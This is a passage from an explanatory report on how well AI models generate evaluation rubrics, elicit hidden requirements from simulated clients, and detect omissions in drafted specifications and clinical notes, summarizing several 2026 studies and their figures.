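Ranking criteria by recurrence favors the wrong ones in two ways. Near-duplicates push each other up the list, so the reviewer reads the same point repeatedly, as in the refund example. And a requirement that came up only once gets a low score, however important it is. The refund agent's account thief might appear once in 400 proposals, because only one line of search leads there. The score is still good enough to remove some noise, though too weak to pick a short list. Given one criterion that matches the experts' list and one that doesn't, it ranks the matching one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.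 Dropping the lowest-scoring 30% of the pool improved the balance of precision and recall (F1, their harmonic mean) by 6.6 points.

Asking a model to cut the criteria was worse. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model judge the criteria individually in one trial and choose one representative from each cluster of similar criteria in another. Both methods lowered F1 by 9.8 points because the model discarded useful criteria that were rare in the pool.

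A reviewer can do several things about this, though nobody has tested them on these pools. Merging duplicates first makes room for other criteria. The reviewer can then choose each criterion for what it adds to those already chosen. The reviewer can also record which search produced each criterion and take some from every search. Karkehabadi and colleagues' system lost part of this record because it kept only the first source when it removed duplicates. For a specification, the reviewer should also ask what would happen if each requirement were missing, and read rare proposals whose omission would have serious consequences before common ones whose omission would have minor consequences.

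Filters designed for scoring answers can remove requirements that an audit should catch. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, has a model turn uncovered parts of a request into new criteria. The model is instructed to skip any criterion that doesn't trace back to the user's own words or that every plausible answer would satisfy. Both rules make sense for telling good answers from better ones. In an audit, though, the first would remove requirements that the client needs but never mentioned. The second might remove the rule against disclosing another customer's data, because most agents obey it most of the time.

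### Human and model rubrics as guides for a judge

Rubrics are meant to help someone judge answers, so researchers also measure how much worse the judging gets when a model writes the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points across seven judge models. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a gain of 27.1 points, or 47% in relative terms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites the *RubricBench* result as an average improvement of 27%, but that figure is in percentage points.

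Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For each request, two annotators independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no checks without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists into one rubric. A judge model then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human rubric. In a smaller trial on 100 pairs, people did the judging instead. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, so the weakness was in the rubrics and not just in how models apply them.

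The 27-point gap probably overstates the difference on everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues selected hard pairs, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Several judges scored below chance without a rubric. Irrelevant criteria can also mislead a judge, so accuracy doesn't measure omissions alone. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's accuracy on a different benchmark fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9% with model-written rubrics.

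Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria directly against the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, while 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from general criteria that people wrote.

As in the due-diligence study, generating more didn't help. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of 4 left Gemini 3 Flash at about 57% accuracy and slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Rounds of revision also had little effect. But with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75%.

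### The kinds of criteria that models miss

In RubricBench, many of the criteria missing from model-written rubrics concern whether the request should be carried out as written. One user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this and define a subset of cases to support, while the model's rubric requires particular libraries and design patterns. Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that makes up a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

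The same pattern holds for refusals. On safety requests, judges using model-written rubrics were right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with at least 89% for judges using human-written ones. In one case, a user requested a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body, and the model's rubric checked whether the answer included the requested details. A drafter that assumes a request should be fulfilled will write criteria for fulfilling it and leave out when the system should stop, ask or refuse. The refund draft has the same gap, with no rule for a late return or an unanswered payment request.

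Models also omit details that depend on the situation. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares model-written rubrics with those physicians wrote for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. In one conversation, a woman is in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria include working with the staff to arrange transport, raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first, and massaging the uterus for heavy bleeding after the birth. The model's rubric includes urgent transfer and some warning signs, but has nothing on the cord or on massage. It also has a criterion against managing complications without professional care, which might penalize some of the first aid the physicians wanted.

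To measure such omissions, Dhole and Agichtein define the share of expert criteria that have no sufficiently similar counterpart in the model's list:

Missed@*τ* = (expert criteria whose best match has a similarity below *τ*) / (all expert criteria)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. With *τ* = 0.2, a model working from the conversation alone missed 56.4% of the physicians' criteria. RubricRAG is their remedy. It searches for similar conversations that already have expert rubrics and shows these to the model as examples, which reduced the share missed to 41.2%. In the childbirth case, the new rubric had more on preparing for transport, but still nothing on the cord or on massage. It also repeated itself, with one criterion that rewarded advice to transfer and another that penalized its absence.

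Karkehabadi and colleagues sorted the 30 omissions left on one of their development tasks, where they used a stricter judge. In 40% the missing element was a name or a figure, and 20% required knowledge from outside the documents. Another 15% concerned the memo as a whole, such as a total across its sections. For the remaining 25%, the requirement was in the pool but under the wrong line of search. These shares are only a rough guide because they come from one task. Some omissions occurred because the software had dropped tables when converting the documents to text. Restoring the tables raised recall on that task from 0.684 to 0.763.

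Some expert criteria are habits or house rules that nobody has written down. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover them from reviewers' margin comments on drafts. A model infers a rubric from past comments, uses it to predict the comments on other drafts, and revises it where the predictions are wrong. Averaged over nine tasks, the match between predicted and actual comments rose from 2.9 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.9 with the final one. However, a model had written the comments for seven of those tasks. On the two with human reviewers, scores rose by only 0.4 points for research proposals and 0.7 for essays. Past expert comments therefore help a drafter, but the evidence for a large effect comes mostly from model-written comments.

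### How far to trust the matching

All of these recall figures depend on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared model and physician rubrics on 105 HealthBench conversations. F1 was around 0.5 with one matching prompt and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counted matches in two ways. When a generated criterion had to give the same expected value as the expert one, such as the correct debt ratio, five existing methods covered 13% to 46% of the expert criteria. When it only had to require the ratio, they covered 47% to 95%. Longer lists do better on the looser count. By that count, one method, Qworld, covered more than Lee and colleagues' own system, yet its ranking of the answers agreed least with the experts' ranking.

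Dhole and Agichtein don't specify which similarity measure they used to calculate their miss rates. The average similarity between the two sets of rubrics was above 0.5 when a model rated it, but about 0.2 on measures of shared wording. Because a threshold of 0.2 splits the criteria roughly in half, they seem to have used a measure of shared wording, which would count many good paraphrases as omissions.

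The due-diligence matcher may err in the other direction, by counting too many matches. When Karkehabadi and colleagues used the experts' list to select proposals, ten proposals reached a recall of 0.445. The expert lists average 62 entries, so those ten proposals matched about 28 entries, or nearly three each. Some entries are as narrow as a single contract value, so either the proposals combined several requirements or the matcher counted matches too loosely. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the criteria and matched them, and no person checked its decisions. A model matching its own criteria may interpret a vague one more specifically than the wording supports, and errors shared between models are a wider problem for audits. Zhang and colleagues' recall figures are more trustworthy because they used a separate model as the matcher and had experts label 200 generated criteria, though agreement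 was only 79%.

Skalnes and colleagues propose a test that avoids matching. A model edits an answer as little as needed to satisfy every criterion in the generated rubric, and a judge model then scores the edited answer with the physicians' rubric. If the generated rubric covers what the physicians want, the edited answer should meet some of their criteria that the original failed. The edit produced no improvement with rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and a small one with rubrics by Claude Opus 5. Editing the answer to fail the generated criteria substantially lowered its score on the physicians' rubric. A model-written list can therefore show that a system has become worse, but a system that satisfies the whole list may still lack much of what experts require.

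The experts' lists are fallible too. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to write essential conditions, not an exhaustive checklist, and the senior reviewer kept only points of consensus. Some generated criteria that match nothing in the expert lists may therefore be valid, but Zhang and colleagues count them all in the "hallucination rate". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five judge models look for faults in the physicians' rubrics of HealthBench Professional, which average about two criteria per conversation. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the judges reported that the rubric lacked a criterion that the request implied. No physician checked these reports, and the judges agreed poorly on which rubrics or criteria had a given fault, so the number is weak evidence of how much is missing. Lee and colleagues found confirmed errors in expert finance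 rubrics. Three in-house analysts also compared expert rubrics with those of Lee and colleagues' system for 45 questions, and each preferred the generated ones overall. The analysts didn't know which rubrics were which, so simple loyalty is unlikely to explain their preference.

Reviewers therefore need to classify an unmatched proposal before counting it against the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal exam answers, recommends treating the expert's sheet as a reference rather than the only right answer, and classifying deviations from it before counting them. A proposal may be irrelevant, wrong, a more detailed version of an existing entry, or a requirement that the experts forgot. Suppose a model proposes that the refund agent check whether the customer's bank has already reversed the charge. This matches none of the shop's nine requirements, so it lowers precision.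 But without this check, a customer could get the money back from both the bank and the shop, so the shop may well want to add it as a tenth requirement.

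## Eliciting requirements by asking questions

Some of what a client needs has never been written down, so neither a model nor an expert can copy it. Someone has to elicit it by questioning people or studying their work.

Some of these requirements are tacit. People follow them from habit and don't think to mention them. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a client who asked for each stack in a warehouse to hold one product type where possible. The client also considered a stack mixed if it held two batches of the same product, but the request didn't mention batches. An engineer who sorted by product alone would have followed the request without meeting the client's needs.

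Other requirements are in dispute. At the shop with the refund agent, the support team might want to accept late returns from regular customers while the finance team wants to refuse all late returns. Sometimes nobody has decided, as in a database project at Oracle where the client had not settled whether the system could change data or only read it. If a model fills such a gap with a plausible rule, it makes the client's decision without flagging it.

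### How an elicitation test works

Interviews with real clients are slow, and different clients give different answers, so researchers mostly test models on simulated clients. In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a typical test from 101 website descriptions. Three doctoral students rewrote each description as a full list of requirements, then wrote a short initial request that kept the main functions but dropped the details. For example, a request might mention a search function but not what users can search by. The hidden requirements are those on the full list that are missing from the request. There are 632, or about six per website.

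The interviewing model sees only the initial request. It asks one question per turn, for up to 20 turns, and decides when to stop. After each question, a judge model checks whether the question bears on a hidden requirement that hasn't come out yet. If it does, another model, playing the client, reveals that requirement in a few sentences. If it doesn't, the simulated client politely replies that it doesn't care about the point. It never volunteers anything. The main score is

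elicitation rate = (hidden requirements that the questions bring out) / (all hidden requirements)

which is recall with the hidden requirements as the reference list.

A second score measures efficiency by giving more credit to useful questions that come early:

efficiency = [sum of *h*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)] / [the same sum for a perfect interview of that length]

where *h*ᵢ is 1 if question *i* brings out a new requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shop's simulated client is hiding the four requirements missing from the refund draft. The model asks about late returns, then about how to greet customers, then about payment timeouts, and stops. Its elicitation rate is 2/4, or 50%, and its efficiency is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or 0.70. If it had stopped after the first question, its efficiency would have been a perfect 1 and its elicitation rate only 25%. An auditor should therefore care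 mainly about the elicitation rate.

### Prompts, checklists and newer models

In an encouraging early study, GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews with people who played the client (*LLMREI*; Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025). It elicited up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many common interviewing mistakes as human interviewers do.

The first large simulated test, in February 2026, gave much lower figures. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest elicitation rate of the seven models that Jin and colleagues tested, at 32%. The other six found between 8% and 19% of the requirements. Hardly any model asked about visual style, and the elicitation rate for style preferences was 1% or less. GPT-5.2 used almost all of its 20 turns and still found only 13% of the requirements, so its low rate wasn't caused by stopping too soon. Stopping too soon may have been a problem for DeepSeek. When it reasoned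 before each question, its interviews shortened from 11 turns to 6 and its elicitation rate fell to 19%, although its efficiency rose.

By May, much of the same group had shown that the low rates were partly due to the instructions. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three-sentence prompt from the GPT-4o study, which tells the model to "bombard" the client with questions, reached 39% on the same website test. Prompts that warned the model about common interviewing mistakes reached 52%, and the group's own system, OntoAgent, reached 69%.

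OntoAgent works from a checklist of topics. Before any interview, a model reads the requirements of similar websites and arranges them in a tree. For example, "interaction" might have a branch for search, which contains sorting rules and filters. At the start of an interview, OntoAgent ranks the topics by how well they fit the client's request. It asks about the top one, ranks the rest again after each answer, and drops a whole branch if the client has no interest in it. The checklist alone raised the elicitation rate from 13% to 41%, and ranking topics and dropping branches raised it further.

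| Method | Interaction | Content | Style | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.19 | 0.13 | under 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Three-sentence prompt | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Warnings about common mistakes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| OntoAgent | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Nearly all of OntoAgent's lead over the best prompt comes from style requirements. Experts supplied the top level of its tree, and the three headings there (interaction, content and style) are also the test's categories of hidden requirements. OntoAgent also learned its topics from the same collection of website descriptions as the test, though from different websites. The 69% is therefore a best case, in which the checklist has the right headings. A refund agent's checklist with no heading for fraud would probably uncover as little about account takeover as the plain prompts did about style.

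The October test by Li and colleagues used 49 real projects in areas such as scheduling, delivery routes and forecasting. Forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with a client to build a system, reviewed the projects and listed 266 requirements that had come out only in discussion. They included a requirement if nobody could infer it from the client's request and data, and if knowing it could change the result.

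Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the questions covered between 45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 85% (GPT-6-Astra) of the hidden requirements. Precision, the share of questions that matched a hidden requirement, stayed between 31% and 40%, so the models that covered more requirements were no better at choosing questions. Low precision matters less in an interview than in a draft because an irrelevant question takes the client only a moment, while an irrelevant rule ends up in the test suite.

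At least 91% of each agent's coverage came from its first batch of questions, although the agent could have continued for 30 rounds. The agents' questions covered 73% of the hidden constraints, such as which stock to use first, but only 57% of the requirements about what the data fields meant.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the answers improved an agent's solutions. On four projects, they gave the agent different shares of the answers and scored its solution on a scale where 1 matched the quality of the engineer's accepted solution. The average score was 0.06 with no answers, 0.35 with half of them, 0.46 with three quarters and 0.87 with all of them. The last quarter of the answers produced about half of the improvement. One unknown constraint can make an entire schedule invalid, so an interview with 75% recall may provide far less than 75% of the benefit.

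The recall figure is based on the questions asked, and an agent can ask a good question and still produce a bad result. In a project on restocking shops, an agent asked whether it had to use stock from the same city before buying from a supplier. It then planned to buy an item from the supplier while the local warehouse still held 327 units.

### Vague and changeable clients

Clients also differ in how well they answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, simulated three types, based on records of real developers talking to coding agents. One gives precise answers and keeps to them, another answers vaguely, and another changes their mind. In each of 341 tasks, the model started from a request of about a dozen words for a game, a small app or a website. It asked questions for up to 20 rounds and then wrote a requirements document. The full documents behind the requests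 averaged 193 requirements each. A judge model scored the model's version by

alignment = (requirements covered − requirements contradicted) / (all requirements)

The average over six models was 0.61 with the precise client, 0.43 with the vague one and 0.44 with the changeable one. It was 0.21 when the models wrote the document without asking questions, so interviewing even the vague client helped. Interviewing also led to better software. Websites that GPT-5.6 Sol built from the short request scored 0.27, compared with 0.38 for those built from the document it wrote unaided and 0.66 for those built after an interview.

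Models differed widely in how much they adapted to the client. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the precise client but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague one. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with every client. Stopping that early works poorly with clients who change their minds, because their new requirements often came out only after several rounds.

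A higher share of useful questions did not go with better documents. Gemini had the highest share, at 33%, but its documents scored only 0.36. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, at 20%, and the best documents, at 0.73. Part of the explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol kept questioning vague clients, which lowers the share. It also wrote the best documents when it asked nothing, so it must have been good at filling gaps unaided. It may also have had an unfair advantage, because Chen and colleagues used the same model to play the client. But the pattern also appeared when they ran two models inside coding agents, where the questions improved and the documents got worse.

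### Questions not asked and answers not written down

A model that interviews a client can miss a requirement in two ways. It may never ask about the requirement, or it may leave it out of the document after the client discloses it. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Oracle, measured both.

The study is based on one real project, a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries, which a human engineer had delivered over four months. From the project's records, Liu and colleagues compiled 17 requirements that the client had settled and six decisions it had left open. Each of fifteen models then interviewed a simulated client 30 times. The opening request revealed three, one or none of the 17 requirements, and the model had to find the rest.

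Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly stating an average of 82% of the withheld requirements in its final documents, while Claude Opus 5 stated 81%. The open-weight models scored between 42% and 49%. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, scored 43% on the Oracle test, higher than any of the seven models scored on the website test in February, so the rise from 32% in February to 82% in November can't be attributed entirely to better models. The Oracle test was easier in at least one respect, since a model could ask several questions in one turn.

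Over all 450 conversations, there were 7,050 chances to find a withheld requirement:

| | Correct in the final document | Missing or wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client disclosed it | 3,248 | 874 | 4,122 |
| Client did not disclose it | 979 | 1,949 | 2,928 |
| Total | 4,227 | 2,823 | 7,050 |

The documents correctly included 4,227 of the 7,050 requirements, or 60%. The client disclosed 4,122, and 874 of those (21%) were missing from the documents or recorded incorrectly. These 874 make up 31% of all missing or incorrect requirements, and the other 69% never came up in the conversation. If the models had correctly recorded everything they heard, the overall rate would have been 72%. If they had instead elicited every requirement but still failed to record 21% correctly, it would have been 79%. To get much higher, an interviewer needs to improve at both eliciting requirements and recording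 them.

Some of the missed requirements were important. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the withheld requirements but missed the limits on response time, which the finished system had to meet.

The lower left of the table shows 979 requirements that the models got right although the client had not disclosed them in the conversation, presumably by inferring them from the project's files or from general knowledge. Liu and colleagues could tell that these were right because they had the list of requirements, but in an ordinary draft a correct guess looks the same as a wrong one, such as the rule that Roman numerals must be in capitals. An auditor can separate the two by noting beside each rule which answer from the client supports it, then asking the client about the rules with no support. Checking whether each answer has a matching rule would also expose the 874.

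These counts depend on a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A person rechecked 51 requirements in three conversations and agreed with the model on 82% of the decisions about disclosure but only 71% of those about the final document, so the 21% is approximate.

A more detailed request from the client did not remove the need for questions. Fourteen of the 17 requirements were absent from every version of the client's opening request. The Claude models drew out 71% of these 14 when the request was vaguest and 54% when it was most detailed. A detailed request may lead a model to treat the information it has as sufficient.

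A separate pass over the transcript might recover some of the lost answers. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in June at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Staff recorded twelve interviews of about an hour each, usually with several people present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts and listed the requirements the speakers had stated. At the best of four settings, it found all of them, with a precision of 73%. Most of its false positives were descriptions of manual work that it mistook for requests to automate that work.

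This is better than the 79% of answers that survived at Oracle, but the task was easier. The twelve interviews contained only about 16 stated requirements, and Sivakumar and colleagues chose the best setting using the same transcripts on which they report results. Still, the pass takes little effort, and a false alarm at this stage only means asking the client another question.

### Recording a decision as open

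Sometimes a question has no answer yet, and the right result is to record it as open. In one of the Oracle conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol asked whether the generated queries had to be strictly read-only, and the client replied that this was undecided. The model later asked whether to block other commands until there was a decision, and that was undecided too. In its final document, the model listed the matter as open and did not treat the lack of a decision as permission to change data.

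It handled other gaps the same way. The client wanted 90% of responses within 15 seconds but had not decided when the timer should start and stop. The client also wanted few queries to fail to compile but had not defined which database operation counts as compiling. The final document had eleven such entries, some of which were not among the six open decisions Liu and colleagues had listed.

To build and test the system, the researchers had to choose provisional answers. They timed the model's response but not the database query. One version took 16.2 seconds, which was over the limit. Because the report on that version still marked the timing rule as open, readers would not mistake a later change to the rule for an unexplained change in the system. In the refund draft, an entry such as "late returns: undecided, pass to a human for now" would also mark the rule as open, and would give the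 tester a situation to test and a provisional result to expect.

We don't know how often models do this, because the example comes from a single conversation and the recovery rate doesn't count open decisions. A model that invented answers to all six open decisions would score just as well on the other 17 requirements as one that recorded the six as open.

### How far simulated clients resemble real ones

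Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against 33 recorded interviews with people. They replayed the interviewer's 555 turns and let the simulated client answer in place of the person. It disclosed a requirement in 8% of the cases where the person had not, and withheld a requirement in 13% of the cases where the person had disclosed it. These responses are fairly close to people's, but the simulated client received a label telling it whether each question was relevant, so the check didn't test whether it could recognize a relevant question.

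Two experts reviewed 1,303 of the simulated client's answers for the 49 business projects. One found that the project's records supported 96% of the answers, and the other found that they supported 90%. Answers contradicted earlier answers more often than they directly contradicted the records.

A simulated client can answer accurately and still be unrealistic, because people often give more information than the question asks for. In one interview that Korn and colleagues report, the model asked the owner of three ski resorts which staff would use the system and what access they needed. The owner listed the roles with approximate headcounts, and added that staff in one department should be able to see their department's stock at the other resorts. A simulated client that answers only the question would probably have left out the last point. This may partly explain why the three-sentence prompt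 did worse on the website test than GPT-4o did with people, though the two studies also used different projects and lists.

In other ways, simulated clients are too easy to interview. They have the complete list of requirements and never forget an item. The resort owner, by contrast, had to check with the team when the model asked which existing software the new system had to work with. Each simulated client also gives a single view for a whole organization, so none of these tests measures whether a model can discover that finance and support disagree. Li and colleagues add that real clients revise requirements after seeing a first version, but their simulated client never does. Trials with people would settle some of these questions, but the ones so far are small. In one, six students compared OntoAgent with three prompts and rated its effectiveness 5.9 out of 7, against 5.1 for the best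 prompt, but these ratings were impressions and the students did not count requirements.

The more basic limitation is that somebody already knew every hidden requirement in these tests. Li and colleagues kept a requirement only if the records contained the client's answer to it. On the website test, if a model asks about something important that the annotators forgot, the reply is that the client doesn't care, though a real client might be grateful for the question.

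Sivakumar and colleagues looked for needs that clients had not stated. They gave Claude the eSentire transcripts and a description of the company's tools, and it proposed 104 "latent" requirements, such as automatic screening of recorded calls that team leads were checking by ear. Two experts from the company judged that about 75% of the proposals would save time, though they agreed only moderately about which ones, and they found many of the proposals new. But a proposal that would save time is not necessarily something the system must do, and recall cannot be calculated because there is no list of the true latent requirements. The proposals also grew out of complaints the staff had already made, so they are unlikely to include a danger that nobody at the company had noticed.

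The refund agent's payment timeout is a danger of this sort. A shop manager may not know that a payment service can send the money and lose the reply. If the model raises the possibility, the manager can decide what should happen, but the knowledge has come from the model. If neither thinks of it, the interview can't uncover it. Hazard analysis can still find requirements that no client would mention, because it starts from the harm a system could do.

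## Reading a draft for omissions

In the simplest audit, which needs no client, an auditor gives the draft to a reviewer, either a person or a model, and asks whether anything is missing. This is an open question because the reviewer has to think of possible omissions. A closed check is a yes-or-no question about one named item, such as whether the draft specifies what the refund agent does when the payment tool times out. Models are much better at closed checks than at open questions, so the hard part of an audit is deciding which items to check.

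### Why absence is harder to detect than error

A reviewer who sees a $1,000 refund limit in the draft can ask the shop about it, but nothing in the draft prompts the reviewer to ask about a missing rule on late returns.

Models have had trouble finding omissions even when given the missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and on poems they did so almost perfectly. Their scores fell by an average of 57% when they had to find removed lines. Studies from 2026 have found the same gap in newer models.

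Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a transformer (the design behind these models) uses to draw on earlier text. The model gives every piece of text a key and finds relevant pieces by matching against those keys. A removed line has no key, so there is nothing to match. When the researchers put a placeholder at each gap, scores rose by an average of 36%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a placeholder also marks where the gap is. An auditor couldn't add placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are.

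The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, possibly because they can fill a long gap more easily by continuing to copy the original. A draft that lacks a single rule may therefore be harder to audit than one that lacks a whole topic.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

A specification audit has no complete original to compare with the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to this. Some doctors use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A judge model can then check the note against the transcript for problems, but the two use different wording, and a good note leaves out much of the conversation.

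The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair is complete, and the other is a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it has something added or altered. Fox and colleagues could not use notes written by clinicians as the standard, because each of the 98 they audited had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, so they built lists of facts from the transcripts instead. Removing a fact was also difficult, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 44% failed verification.

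To measure how well a judge separates the two notes in a pair, they calculated

discrimination = (pairs where the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) / (all pairs)

so a judge that guesses gets 0.5. They tested eight designs, which differed in whether the judge checked only accuracy or completeness too, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

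In practice a judge sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. The design with the best discrimination flagged 8% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, which is no better than chance. The most sensitive design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Results depend partly on the model. All eight designs used a GPT model as the judge. With a Gemini model and the same prompt, one design flagged 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of complete notes. It was still better at detecting added or altered content (discrimination of 0.96) than omissions (0.68).

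### Remedies that changed little

Asking about completeness helped slightly, as did using a score and asking eight times. Together, these changes raised discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, which is still too low to be useful.

Rewording the prompt did little more to improve detection. The prompt for one judge, which the researchers' company uses in its product, included an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16% to 13%, while replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised detection to 26%. With all three versions of the prompt, the judge flagged 12% of complete notes.

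Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The most promising new prompt gained 5.2 points of discrimination on the notes used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on held-out notes. A team that tuned its reviewer on a few familiar drafts could see a similar gain and easily mistake it for progress.

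Letting the judge reason before answering was more effective. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, it raised the discrimination of a simple completeness prompt from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those changes and detecting omissions did not close.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Two methods worked, and both replace the open question with closed checks. The first is a pipeline in which a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades those by severity. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

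The second method is a single prompt that GEPA produced in an earlier search. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did poorly during the search because the judge had no room to reason and could hardly follow this instruction. With room to reason, the judge gave complete notes a perfect 10 so consistently that any lower score could be used to flag a possible omission.

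| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline with closed checks | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents. But it flags a note only with a low score, so someone has to reread the whole note. The pipeline's flag includes the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin. Both methods miss most omissions, but they do better on critical ones. The single prompt catches 59% of those and the pipeline 40%.

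Most of the improvement came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. When the judge received the pipeline's list but still gave one overall score, discrimination on the held-out set rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With separate verdicts, it was 0.79. An auditor who gives a model a checklist should therefore ask for an answer to every item and keep the answers separate. Complete notes contained an average of 95% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 93%, so one missing fact barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on that average caught 8% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 21%.

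The list also has to be selective. A cruder version of the method listed about 62 facts without grading them and flagged a note if any were missing, which flagged 99% of the complete notes. When the pipeline's rule included facts of moderate importance, detection rose to 59%, but the pipeline also flagged 36% of complete notes. Clinicians leave such facts out for good reasons, just as a shop may leave the wording of an apology to its agent. A failed closed check may or may not indicate an omission, so it gives the auditor a question to ask the people responsible.

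These results call for some caution because Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and their pipeline resembles the method they used to build the benchmark, which could favor it. The cruder version had its own prompts and separated the pairs about as well, so the resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. They also ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial products. The pipeline flagged 52% of the notes with a known omission and 22% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold, it flagged only 32% and 5%, so a team can't assume that a threshold set on artificial examples will suit its own drafts.

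### The omission that both methods miss

Sometimes a fact is missing from its proper section but still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, the assessment at the end might mention an examination finding that is no longer in the examination section. The benchmark has 57 such notes. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

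A doctor in a hurry may overlook the fact in these notes, even if one could argue that nothing is missing because a careful reader will find it. In 55 of the 61 cases built for the benchmark (a few were not evaluated), the remaining mention was under a different heading.

A specification can have the same fault. Suppose the refund draft has no rule for late returns, but a sample conversation at the end shows the agent passing a late return to a human. The draft would pass a yes-or-no check on whether it mentions late returns, but a tester working through the numbered rules would write no test for them. It is safer to ask for the number of the rule that covers late returns. Fox and colleagues suggest something similar for notes, checking each section separately, but have not tested it.

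### Where the list for a specification comes from

The clinical judges had a transcript that contained every fact they needed. A specification audit rarely has one, and without it the method has nothing to list. The audit's recall is limited by the list:

share of omissions found = (share of omissions on the list) × (share of those that the checks catch)

If the list includes 60% of the omissions and the checks catch 80% of those, the audit finds 48%. Better checks could raise this to 60% at most.

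If someone interviewed the client, the interview record can supply part of the list, including answers that were left out of the draft. The auditor needs other sources for requirements that no client mentioned. The shop's complaints might include a split claim, its previous policy might have a rule for late returns, and the agent's list of tools might help the auditor identify the payment timeout. A hazard analysis such as STPA can add items missing from all these records.

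### Reviewers can question only what they can name

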